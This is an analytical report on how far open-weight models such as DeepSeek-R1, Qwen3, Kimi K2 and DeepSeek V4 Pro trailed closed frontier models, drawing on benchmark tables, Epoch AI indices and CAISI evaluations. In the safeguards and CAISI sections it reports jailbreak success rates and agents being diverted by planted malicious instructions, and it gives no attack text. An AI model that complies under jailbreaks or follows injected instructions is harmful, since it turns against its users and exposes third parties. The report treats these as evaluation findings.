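The January 2025 version of *DeepSeek-R1* describes the model's performance on reasoning tasks as comparable to that of o1-1217, the version of OpenAI's o1 dated 17 December 2024.

| Test | o1-preview | o1 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 44.6% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (contest programming, rating) | 1,258 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
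| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | – | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | – | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | – | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.3% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 92.3% | 91.8% | 90.8% |
| SimpleQA (little-known facts) | – | 47.0% | 30.1% |

The paper reports results for both o1 and R1 on ten tests, including two that are not in the table, and each model was ahead on five. R1 never led by more than 2.5 points, and its lead on AIME 2024 amounts to a tenth of a question on a 15-question exam. o1 led by much more on some tests, especially SimpleQA and Aider Polyglot. Even o1-preview, the older and weaker OpenAI model, did slightly better than R1 on GPQA Diamond and MMLU.

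DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because OpenAI's API was hard to reach from mainland China. The two companies may have tested under different conditions, so differences of a point or two mean little. The Codeforces ratings are especially hard to compare because each company simulated its own set of contests.

R1 might also have seen some of the test problems, or discussions of them, in its training data. DeepSeek removed about six million texts that overlapped with mathematics tests, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their filter could not catch paraphrases. They therefore tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, which took place after its training. R1 solved 75% of the problems, o1 80% and V3 22%. Memorised answers cannot explain R1's score, so R1 really had become much better at mathematics than V3.

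The paper later went through peer review, which is rare for a leading AI model, and Nature published it on 17 September 2025. Nature Asia's press release gives the same AIME scores of 77.9% for R1-Zero and 79.8% for R1. In Science News's *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", allowing others to check and improve its algorithms. DeepSeek did not publish the training data. During the review, it denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

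### What the 130 days measure

R1 was released 130 days after o1-preview. Raschka also gives 130 days as R1's lag on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, but the two figures measure different things.

On the ECI, R1 scored 139.9, above o1-preview at 136.0 and below the full o1 at 142.8. V3 had fallen almost three points short of o1-preview, so for 130 days, until R1, only closed models offered o1-preview's level of capability. Open-weight developers had needed 16 months to match GPT-4. Under the strict rule, R1's lag is measured from o1, the first closed model to score at least 139.9. Epoch AI's table lists o1's announcement on 5 December and the version it tested on 17 December, so R1 was 46 or 34 days behind. The margins of error for R1 and o1 overlap, so under the lenient rule R1 might count as having caught up completely.

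Raschka's 130-day lag means that o1-preview was the first closed model to score at least as high as R1 on the Progress Index, so R1 at best matched it on that scale. The lag doesn't measure how far below o1-preview R1 may have scored, because OpenAI had raised the frontier in one large jump. Any open-weight model released on 20 January that scored between the old level and the new one would have been 130 days behind. V3, for example, was not a reasoning model and scored well below o1-preview, but on the ECI the strict rule puts it only 105 days behind.

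Open-weight models can match closed ones earlier on a single test, and in mathematics they did so in less than four months. QwQ-32B-Preview, a small open-weight reasoning model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2024, solved 50.0% of the AIME 2024 problems in the comparison by Guo and colleagues, while o1-preview solved 44.6%. But QwQ was a much narrower model, scoring only 54.5% on GPQA Diamond, almost 19 points below o1-preview.

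### Evidence that R1 had not caught up

R1 did worse on tests that DeepSeek had not chosen. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, R1 was the first really capable open-weight reasoning model on WeirdML, but it did not match OpenAI's reasoning models. DeepSeek released an improved version of R1 on 28 May 2025, which also scored below o1. Eleven months after o1-preview, no open-weight model had matched the advance made by OpenAI's first reasoning models. The post calls its conclusions tentative because they rest on few models.

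Cloutier and colleagues also found that R1 was behind at its release, by 12.1 points on their scale. Their tests for reasoning models included AIME problems and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. The gap was about a third the size of the one in 2023, when Llama 2 trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo by 35.8 points. In their results, only the May 2025 version of R1 closed the gap, 8.5 months after OpenAI had opened it.

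The 8.5-month lag is measured from the release of o1-preview, but the scores may come from a later model. Cloutier and colleagues mostly call the closed model o1, and OpenAI has since removed o1-preview from its API. R1 also beat o1-preview by 35 points on AIME 2024, so it would be surprising if R1 trailed o1-preview by 12 points overall. If Cloutier and colleagues tested the full o1, the lag from its announcement to the May version of R1 was less than six months.

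The ECI gives a similar result for the May version of R1, which scored 142.2, half a point below o1. The strict rule puts it 174 days behind o1's announcement, up from 46 days for the January version. The lag grew even though R1 had improved by more than two points, because the first closed model at R1's level was still o1, which was now four months older. OpenAI had since released o3, which scored 147.3.

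R1's strengths and weaknesses fit its training. It matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming, where DeepSeek could check millions of answers automatically. This kind of reinforcement learning does little to teach a model new facts, and R1 was 17 points behind o1 on SimpleQA. Guo and colleagues write that they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took too long to evaluate, and that R1 was not much better at it than V3. They also note that R1 could not use tools such as search engines. DeepSeek's claim to have matched o1 on reasoning tasks was therefore roughly right for the kinds of problems R1 had trained on, but wrong as a description of the two models overall.

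### Safeguards and the reaction to the release

DeepSeek's own safety tests give an early example of how a reasoning model can lose a safeguard when it becomes downloadable. Guo and colleagues put harmful questions to several models, first plainly and then with jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around refusals. With jailbreaks, the share of unsafe replies rose from 25% to 86% for R1 and from 9% to 12% for o1. DeepSeek's online service adds a separate filter that reviews suspicious conversations, and with it on, 4% of R1's replies to the jailbreak prompts were unsafe. The filter is not part of the weights, so Guo and colleagues recommend that companies offering R1 to others build their own.

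Cloutier and colleagues recall that R1's release also set off a violent stock sell-off, but that shares of companies that profit from spending on AI infrastructure recovered quickly. They think hardly anyone went on to use R1 for economically valuable work. R1 had more influence on research. A researcher interviewed by Scientific American thought that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have taken some inspiration from it.

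## Qwen, Kimi and GLM take the open-weight lead, February to December 2025

In February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 was the strongest open-weight model, and Meta was about to release the successor to Llama 3. Three more models set open-weight records on the ECI before the end of the year, two from DeepSeek and one from Alibaba. Moonshot and Z.ai were close behind, and Meta was no longer a contender. The best open-weight score rose from 139.9 to 146.5, but the best closed score rose from 142.8 to 154.2, so the gap more than doubled.

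The table uses the data Epoch AI published with its May 2026 estimate. The last column gives the lag under the strict rule, counted from the first closed model that scored at least as high. For o1 the count starts at its announcement on 5 December 2024, and for o3 at its release on 16 April 2025.

| Release in 2025 | Model | Total parameters | Training compute | ECI | Lag (strict rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
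| 5 April | Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 400 billion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 133.1 | 6.7 months |
| 29 April | Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 235 billion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 139.7 | 4.8 months |
| 28 May | DeepSeek-R1, May version | 671 billion | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 | 5.7 months |
| 12 July | Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 1 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 140.6 | 7.2 months |
| 25 July | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking (Alibaba) | 235 billion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.8 | 3.3 months |
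| 5 August | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | about 120 billion | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.8 | 8.0 months |
| 30 September | GLM-4.6 (Z.ai) | 355 billion | 4.4 × 10^24 | 141.4 | 9.8 months |
| 6 November | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.6 | 6.7 months |
| 1 December | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 | 7.5 months |
| 22 December | GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | 355 billion | 4.4 × 10^24 | 144.6 | 8.9 months |

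All of these are mixture-of-experts models, and each took less than a quarter of the training compute that Epoch estimates for GPT-4. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25 operations, more than 13 times the largest figure in the table.

### Llama 4

Llama 4 Maverick was trained with about a seventeenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. It still scored four points higher, but it only matched DeepSeek-V3, which was already three months old, and was almost seven points below R1. Alibaba released Qwen3 three weeks after Maverick. In Alibaba's own comparison of the two base models (before any training as assistants), Qwen3 had a little over half of Maverick's parameters but scored higher on 14 of 15 tests and a hundredth of a point lower on the other.

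Meta also damaged its credibility with the launch. It advertised a very high user rating on Chatbot Arena, but the rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked far lower.

Lambert (2026), who develops open models at the research institute Ai2, recalls in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the open-weight models people compared with the frontier had almost always been Llamas, and that over the following year they all came from China. Researchers in both the US and China ran their experiments on Llama while it led, but by early 2026 they usually chose Qwen. Meta's next leading model, Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was closed.

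### What Qwen3 contributed

Qwen3 is a family of eight models with 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. The largest uses 22 billion parameters for each token, compared with 37 billion for DeepSeek-V3, but Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, almost two and a half times as many as DeepSeek used. The usual rule for estimating training compute gives 6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^24 operations, which matches Epoch's figure. Alibaba therefore used more compute than DeepSeek to train a smaller model that costs less to run.

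To get enough training text for Qwen3, Alibaba used an earlier Qwen model that can process images to extract text from PDF documents, and a second model to clean it up (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). It used other Qwen models to generate textbooks, exercises and code. Together these methods produced trillions of tokens. The first 30 trillion tokens of training covered general knowledge in 119 languages, the next five trillion contained more science, mathematics and code, and a final stage trained the model to handle longer documents.

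Alibaba then taught the model to reason, starting with worked solutions from its earlier reasoning model QwQ-32B. It kept this stage short so that reinforcement learning would have room to improve on those solutions. For reinforcement learning, it used DeepSeek's GRPO method on only 3,995 problems, chosen to be as hard as possible while still within the model's reach. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1% over 170 training steps. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had trained for 10,400 steps, but it started without any examples of reasoning.

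The resulting model always reasoned at length, which wastes time and money on easy questions. R1 had the same drawback, so a company that also wanted quick answers had to run a second model. Alibaba trained Qwen3 further on examples with and without reasoning, each labelled by mode, so that users could switch modes within a single model. Users could also limit the length of the reasoning. When the model reached the limit, the software stopped the reasoning and inserted an instruction to answer immediately. Qwen3 could answer from unfinished reasoning even though Alibaba had not trained it to, and its scores rose steadily as the limit increased.

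Alibaba trained six of the eight models mainly by distillation from the two larger ones. Each small model first trained on text that a large model had generated. It then generated its own answers, and training moved the probabilities it gave to each possible next token towards the large model's. This corrects the small model at every token, whereas reinforcement learning of the kind used for R1 gives one reward for a whole answer. In Alibaba's tests, distillation produced better small models than the full four-stage procedure and took a tenth of the chip-hours.

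Qwen3's April version solved 81.5% of the AIME 2025 problems, slightly more than o1 had in DeepSeek's tests, but scored three points lower than o1 on the broader ECI. In July Alibaba split its largest model into separate versions for reasoning and for quick answers. The reasoning version scored six points higher than the April version. Epoch lists the same training compute for both releases, so the improvement probably came from better training after pretraining. The reasoning version's lag of 3.3 months is the shortest in the table.

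### Kimi, GLM, gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V3.2

Kimi K2 had more parameters than any other model in the table but took less compute to train than all except Maverick. Although it did not reason at length before answering, it scored slightly higher than the January version of R1. In November, Moonshot added reasoning with Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored five points higher than the original K2.

Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, developed GLM-4.5 with Tsinghua University and released it in the summer. Like the first Qwen3, it could either reason or answer directly. *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports that the model has 355 billion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. The paper ranks it third among all the models compared, open or closed, across about 12 reasoning, coding and agentic tests.

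GLM-4.5 had reported scores of 91.0% on AIME 2024 and 64.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Its ranking is hard to confirm because Epoch had too few results to give it an ECI score. Its successor, GLM-4.6, scored 141.4, below models that Alibaba and DeepSeek had released months earlier. GLM-4.7 narrowed the gap in December.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the strongest American open-weight model of the year on the ECI. It was about level with Kimi K2 and five points below the July version of Qwen3. Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher than gpt-oss-120b, but a month after release it had less than 5% as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as gpt-oss had at the same age.

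DeepSeek finished the year with the best open-weight score. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a change that reduces the computation needed to process long texts. In an ordinary model, each new token draws on every earlier token through a step called attention, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. DeepSeek added a small, fast component that scores the earlier tokens for relevance. The main model then attends only to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, or about one in 60 when the text is 128,000 tokens long. The small component still checks every earlier token, but with far less computation.

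Cheaper processing of long texts matters for reasoning models and for agentic tasks, in which a model works over many steps with tools, because both produce a lot of text. DeepSeek's spending on the later stages of V3.2's training equaled more than 10% of the model's pretraining cost, compared with about 5% for R1. DeepSeek also generated over 1,800 simulated environments and 85,000 prompts to train the model on agentic tasks.

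*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes the model's performance as comparable to GPT-5's. On the ECI, V3.2 scored 3.5 points below GPT-5, and the first closed model at V3.2's level was o3, released in April. DeepSeek also built an experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, trained only on reasoning and with a weaker penalty for long answers. It reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and DeepSeek rated its reasoning on a par with that of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released two weeks earlier. As with R1, the claim of a near tie was strongest for problems whose answers a computer can check or a grader can mark.

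### Three months or seven

On 30 October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3). The average score gap was 7 ECI points (interval 0 to 14). Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The two averages differ even though nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight and all the frontier American ones were closed.

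American open-weight models explain little of the difference between the two averages. Only the first average includes them, but Llama 3.1 405B led the best Chinese model on the ECI for just two months, until Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024. Both averages also include the same 14-month lag behind GPT-4.

Most of the difference probably comes from how Epoch calculated the averages. The three-month figure averages over score levels, so it leaves out levels that open-weight models had not yet reached. It therefore excludes o3's level, which had gone unmatched for more than six months by the end of October. The seven-month figure averages over days, so each day that o3's level went unmatched raised it.

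The two estimates also use different rules for near-ties. The US–China comparison counted models as matching only if they scored within one ECI point of each other. The October estimate used the lenient rule, under which R1 could match o1 despite scoring 2.5 points lower in Epoch's October table. Both differences make the October figure shorter. The seven-month figure better reflects how out of date the best available Chinese model was on a typical day.

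Missing test results made the gap in October 2025 look larger than it was. The best open-weight model with a score in Epoch's table at the time was the May version of R1, more than 10 points below GPT-5. Epoch warned that it was probably overstating the gap, because newer models such as gpt-oss-120b had too few results. In the May 2026 data, which include the July version of Qwen3, the gap at the end of October was 4.4 points.

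### CAISI's tests

CAISI, part of the standards institute NIST, ran its own tests instead of combining published scores. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which NIST published on 30 September 2025, summarises the first round. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (both versions of R1 and the newer V3.1) with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other agencies.

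The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the largest gap in software engineering and cyber tasks, where it solved over 20% more tasks. DeepSeek's models also had much weaker safeguards. The May version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that version of R1 were 12 times as likely as those built on frontier American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task.

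The announcement had a political purpose as well as a technical one. In it, the US Commerce Secretary described DeepSeek as "trailing far behind" and called relying on foreign AI dangerous. The scores are more mixed than this suggests, as are those in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
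|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 83.2 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
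| SMT 2025 (contest mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

Kimi K2 Thinking's weakest area was cybersecurity. GPT-5 beat it by 33.5 points on Cybench and 15.1 on CVE-Bench. Kimi K2 Thinking did no better than DeepSeek V3.1 on Cybench, and gpt-oss beat both, although gpt-oss is five points below Kimi K2 Thinking on the ECI. GPT-5 led Kimi K2 Thinking by less than five points on GPQA and on each of the two knowledge tests. On one of the mathematics contests, Kimi K2 Thinking had the highest score of any model tested.

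Kimi K2 Thinking's lag depended strongly on the task. Moonshot's model was clearly better than Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released five and a half months earlier, at science questions and contest mathematics. It was still worse at repairing software and at both cyber tests, so its lag on those three tests was at least five and a half months. CAISI concluded that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release and had advanced the open-weight frontier, but remained behind the leading American models.

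### Preference votes

User votes suggested a much smaller difference. On Chatbot Arena, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model fell from 8.0% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*.

These percentages are differences between ratings, and they are hard to interpret because the rating scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model would shrink the percentages without changing a single vote. The difference in points is more informative. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of the votes between them is

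1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Leading models were rated roughly 1,100 to 1,400 in this period, so a 1.7% lead is about 20 points and corresponds to winning 53% of votes. An 8% lead corresponds to about 63%. By February 2025, then, users who compared answers from the best closed and best open-weight models only slightly preferred the closed model's.

Such votes measure which answer people like better, usually after a short exchange. Users often can't tell whether a difficult answer is correct, and two models that handle an everyday question well will split the votes even if one is much better at hard problems. The votes also provide little evidence about performance on agentic tasks that take hours. Developers can also tune a model to please voters, as Meta did with its experimental version of Maverick. A near tie on Chatbot Arena is therefore compatible with the large differences CAISI found in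 cyber tasks and software engineering.

### The case that the lag was growing again

In May 2025 the *Qwen3 Technical Report* stated that open-weight developers had substantially reduced the gap with closed models. By the summer others doubted this. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, models from three more companies (Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5) had roughly caught up with DeepSeek's R1 but, like R1, had not matched o1.

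*DeepSeek-V3.2* similarly concluded in December that closed models had been improving faster and that the gap "appears to be widening", particularly on complex tasks. It attributes this to open models having inefficient attention for long texts, too little compute in the later stages of training, and weak performance as agents. DeepSeek had reason to stress these problems because it was presenting V3.2 as the solution, but it also had a commercial reason to play down the gap. CAISI's results support its point about agents.

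The ECI scores for the second half of the year fit this view. When Alibaba released the July version of Qwen3, the gap to the best closed model, xAI's Grok 4, was only 1.6 points. By the end of December, the best open-weight score had risen by less than a point, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had raised the best closed score to 154.2, widening the gap to 7.7 points. Under the strict rule, the lag grew from 3.3 months in July to 8.5 months on December 31.

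Much of that increase depends on the July version of Qwen3, whose score is uncertain. Epoch's range is 142.3 to 153.0. At the bottom of that range, the first closed model to match Qwen3 would be o1 instead of o3, and the lag would be 7.6 months instead of 3.3. The July lag would then be about as long as December's. Lambert also thinks the gap was steadier. He puts it at about six months and thinks six to nine months is the most likely range in future. He was surprised that it had not grown more, given how much more the leading American companies could spend on computing, data and research.

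## Early 2026: one model placed two to eight months behind

DeepSeek published the weights of V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. According to yaroslavvb, the model was 2.2 months behind the closed frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. DeepSeek estimated three to six months, and CAISI estimated about eight. All three estimates are for the same model and release date, so the differences must come from the tests, how each tester ran them, and which closed model had scores equivalent to V4 Pro's.

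### V4 Pro and DeepSeek's own estimate

V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. That took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. This is three times the compute of V3 and about twice that of the leading open-weight models of 2025, but less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A smaller version, V4 Flash, uses 13 billion parameters per token and took about a quarter as much compute.

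The main technical change reduces the computation and memory needed to process very long texts. While a model writes, it stores a record of every earlier token and reads that record to produce each new one. V3.2 reduced computation by reading only the entries for the most relevant tokens. V4 also compresses the record by merging the entries for neighbouring tokens. Some layers compress it moderately and then select the most relevant entries, while others compress it much more and read all the entries that remain. On a text of one million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of the memory for the record, even though it uses a third more parameters.

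DeepSeek also reorganised the later stages of training. It trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agentic tasks, using worked examples and then GRPO. It then merged them into a single model with the kind of distillation Alibaba had used for its small Qwen3 models.

At maximum reasoning effort, V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on DeepSeek's reasoning tests and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek concluded that it trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The comparisons imply a somewhat shorter lag of 2.1 to 4.4 months, because closed models first reached V4 Pro's level between the releases of GPT-5.2, which was 4.4 months old when V4 Pro came out, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was 2.1 months old. The lag was longer on agentic tasks, where V4 Pro only approached the level of the five-month-old Claude Opus 4.5 in DeepSeek's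 internal tests.

This was a more modest claim than DeepSeek had made for R1 and V3.2, which it presented as roughly level with leading closed models. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, treats it as a concession in the think tank's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* and calls it broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead. Seven months is outside DeepSeek's range, however. It is also the average that Epoch AI found for the whole period since 2023, which includes the long wait for a match to GPT-4, so it is weak evidence of V4 Pro's own lag.

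The 2.2-month lag is the shortest for any of the 23 open-weight models that set a record on the Intelligence Index. It runs from 17 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6. Under the strict rule, every closed model in the data released before then must have scored lower than V4 Pro. Anthropic had released its larger Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February. If the data include it, the index ranks V4 Pro above Opus 4.6, whereas CAISI found Opus 4.6 well ahead.

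### CAISI's evaluation

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. It committed to the suite beforehand, so it could not pick tests by their results. It describes two of the nine as held out from developers. One is PortBench, an unpublished benchmark built by CAISI in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other is ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set of abstract puzzles, which only a few outside parties may have seen.

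CAISI ran the weights on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It checked the installation by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, with CAISI's overall ability estimates in the last row.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimated) | 32 |
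| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
| PortBench (translating programs) | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 | – |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 | 90 |
| PUMaC 2024 (contest mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
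| SMT 2025 (contest mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 | 92 |
| Overall ability | 1,260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of V4 Pro. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so a 199-point lead multiplies them by 10^(199/400) ≈ 3.1. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should solve it 76% of the time. Opus 4.6's advantage is smaller than this in every row of the table. On ARC-AGI-2, for instance, its odds are only twice V4 Pro's. This is expected under the method, because every benchmark includes some tasks that are easy for both models and some that neither can do, and these shrink the measured difference.

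CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier. If GPT-5 also has about 800 points, the closed frontier rose by 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 54 points a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error equals about two weeks of progress. The margin accounts for chance in the results on these tests, but not for the possibility that different tests would have given a different answer.

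According to CAISI, however, the scores DeepSeek published for the tests it chose make V4 Pro look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI also found that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

### The objections to CAISI's figure

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argue that V4 Pro's low overall score comes from just three tests: the hacking exercises, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The table supports this. In the one-parameter model, when two models attempt the same tasks, their estimated abilities depend only on how many each solves, so a weighted average of the scores is a good guide to where the gap comes from. CAISI weights the five domains equally, and the tests within each domain equally. With these weights, Opus 4.6 averages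 70.7% and V4 Pro 63.1%. ARC-AGI-2 accounts for 3.4 points of the 7.7-point difference, the hacking exercises for 2.8 and PortBench for 1.6. The differences on the other six tests cancel out almost exactly.

The difference may still be real. On four of those six tests, GPQA Diamond and the mathematics contests, all three leading models scored at least 90%, so a large gap could not appear there. The other two are harder for CAISI to explain this way, because no model scored close to 100% on either. V4 Pro was five points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified and two points ahead on FrontierScience.

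Brand and Lambert also have a specific doubt about each of the three tests. CAISI ran only some of the 285 hacking exercises on V4 Pro and used the exercises' estimated difficulties to project a score for the full set. An error in that projection would affect the result, but even if V4 Pro had solved as many exercises as Opus 4.6, the weighted difference would still have been 4.9 points, down from 7.7.

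Outsiders can't check PortBench, which is kept private so that developers can't train on it. CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. Its scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are about six points lower than the official ones, so the method seems to have lowered the closed models' scores too. It is unlikely to explain why V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points.

CAISI committed to the suite in advance, which should remove the suspicion that it dropped tests on which V4 Pro did well, but the choice of tests is still open to question. CAISI already knew from its September 2025 evaluation that DeepSeek's models were weakest at cyber tasks and software engineering, so a suite that gave these two domains 40% of the weight was likely to produce a long lag. Most of that lag would be irrelevant to a company that wants a model for mathematics.

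Another objection is that CAISI ran every model in the same simple agent, which repeatedly lets the model choose a command, runs it and returns the result, until the model finishes or uses up a fixed budget. Brand and Lambert point out that developers train their models to work inside fuller programs, such as Claude Code, and that the models do better there. CAISI chose a common setup to keep the comparison fair. A setup tuned to each model would probably raise all the scores, but nobody has shown that open-weight models would gain more. Brand thinks open-weight models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

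CAISI also reported that the gap between American and Chinese models was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that the Intelligence Index instead shows a roughly constant gap, and suggests that CAISI, as a government body, probably has a political agenda. Brand and Lambert likewise cite an ECI chart in which the lag has stayed between three and seven months since R1.

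CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), shows how much the choice of tests can matter. Published in July, it lists no ARC-AGI-2 results and adds a second hacking benchmark. It matches GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June, with GPT-5.2, a lag of six months. Yet GLM-5.2 scores within about two points of V4 Pro on seven of the eight tests they share, and seven points higher on the eighth, the hacking exercises. CAISI had matched V4 Pro with GPT-5, which is four months older than GPT-5.2. Either the small improvement in hacking or the change in tests was enough to shift the match to a closed model released four months later.

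### How Epoch AI arrived at four months

V4 Pro has no ECI score in the data Epoch AI published with its May 2026 estimate. The four-month estimate is an average for open-weight models between 1 January and 28 May 2026, and it is based on other releases, most recently Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

Epoch AI measured the lag of the best available open-weight model on every day of the period. The table uses the same method under the strict rule.

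| Days in 2026 | Best open-weight model | ECI | First closed model at that level | Lag, first to last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–26 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | o3 (16 April 2025) | 8.5 to 9.4 months |
| 27 January–6 April | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 5.7 to 8.0 months |
| 7–19 April | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | 8.0 to 8.4 months |
| 20 April–28 May | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) | 5.0 to 6.3 months |

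Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 points, above the 150.2 of GPT-5 Pro, the best closed model of October 2025. Gemini 3 Pro passed K2.6's level in November with 153.5, so K2.6 was five months behind when it came out. The average lag over all 148 days in the table is seven months, slightly more than the six Epoch AI gives for the strict rule.

Z.ai's GLM-5.1 shows how sensitive the strict rule can be to small score differences. It scored 149.94 and GPT-5 scored 150.00, so the rule counts GPT-5 as better and gives a lag of eight months. If GLM-5.1 had scored a tenth of a point higher, the next closed model above it would have been GPT-5 Pro, which came out two months after GPT-5, and the lag would have been six months.

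Epoch AI's lenient rule avoids such abrupt jumps. It relies on a resampling method called the bootstrap. Each run draws a random set of benchmark results as large as the original, with some results repeated and others left out.

Epoch AI applies its 5% test to pairs of scores from the same run because both models' scores depend on the same estimates of benchmark difficulty. A random draw that raises K2.6's score often raises GPT-5.5's as well. The two models therefore don't count as equal just because K2.6's range of plausible scores goes up to 159.3, above GPT-5.5's central estimate of 158.2.

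Suppose K2.6 beat GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading closed model at the end of 2025, in 12% of the runs, and GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, in only 3%. (These percentages are invented.) K2.6 would then count as level with the frontier up to the beginning of February, and its lag on release day would be two and a half months instead of five, even though it lost to GPT-5.2 Pro in 88% of the runs. The rule picks the most recent closed model for which the data don't rule out a tie, so the four-month average is closer to a lower limit than to a best guess.

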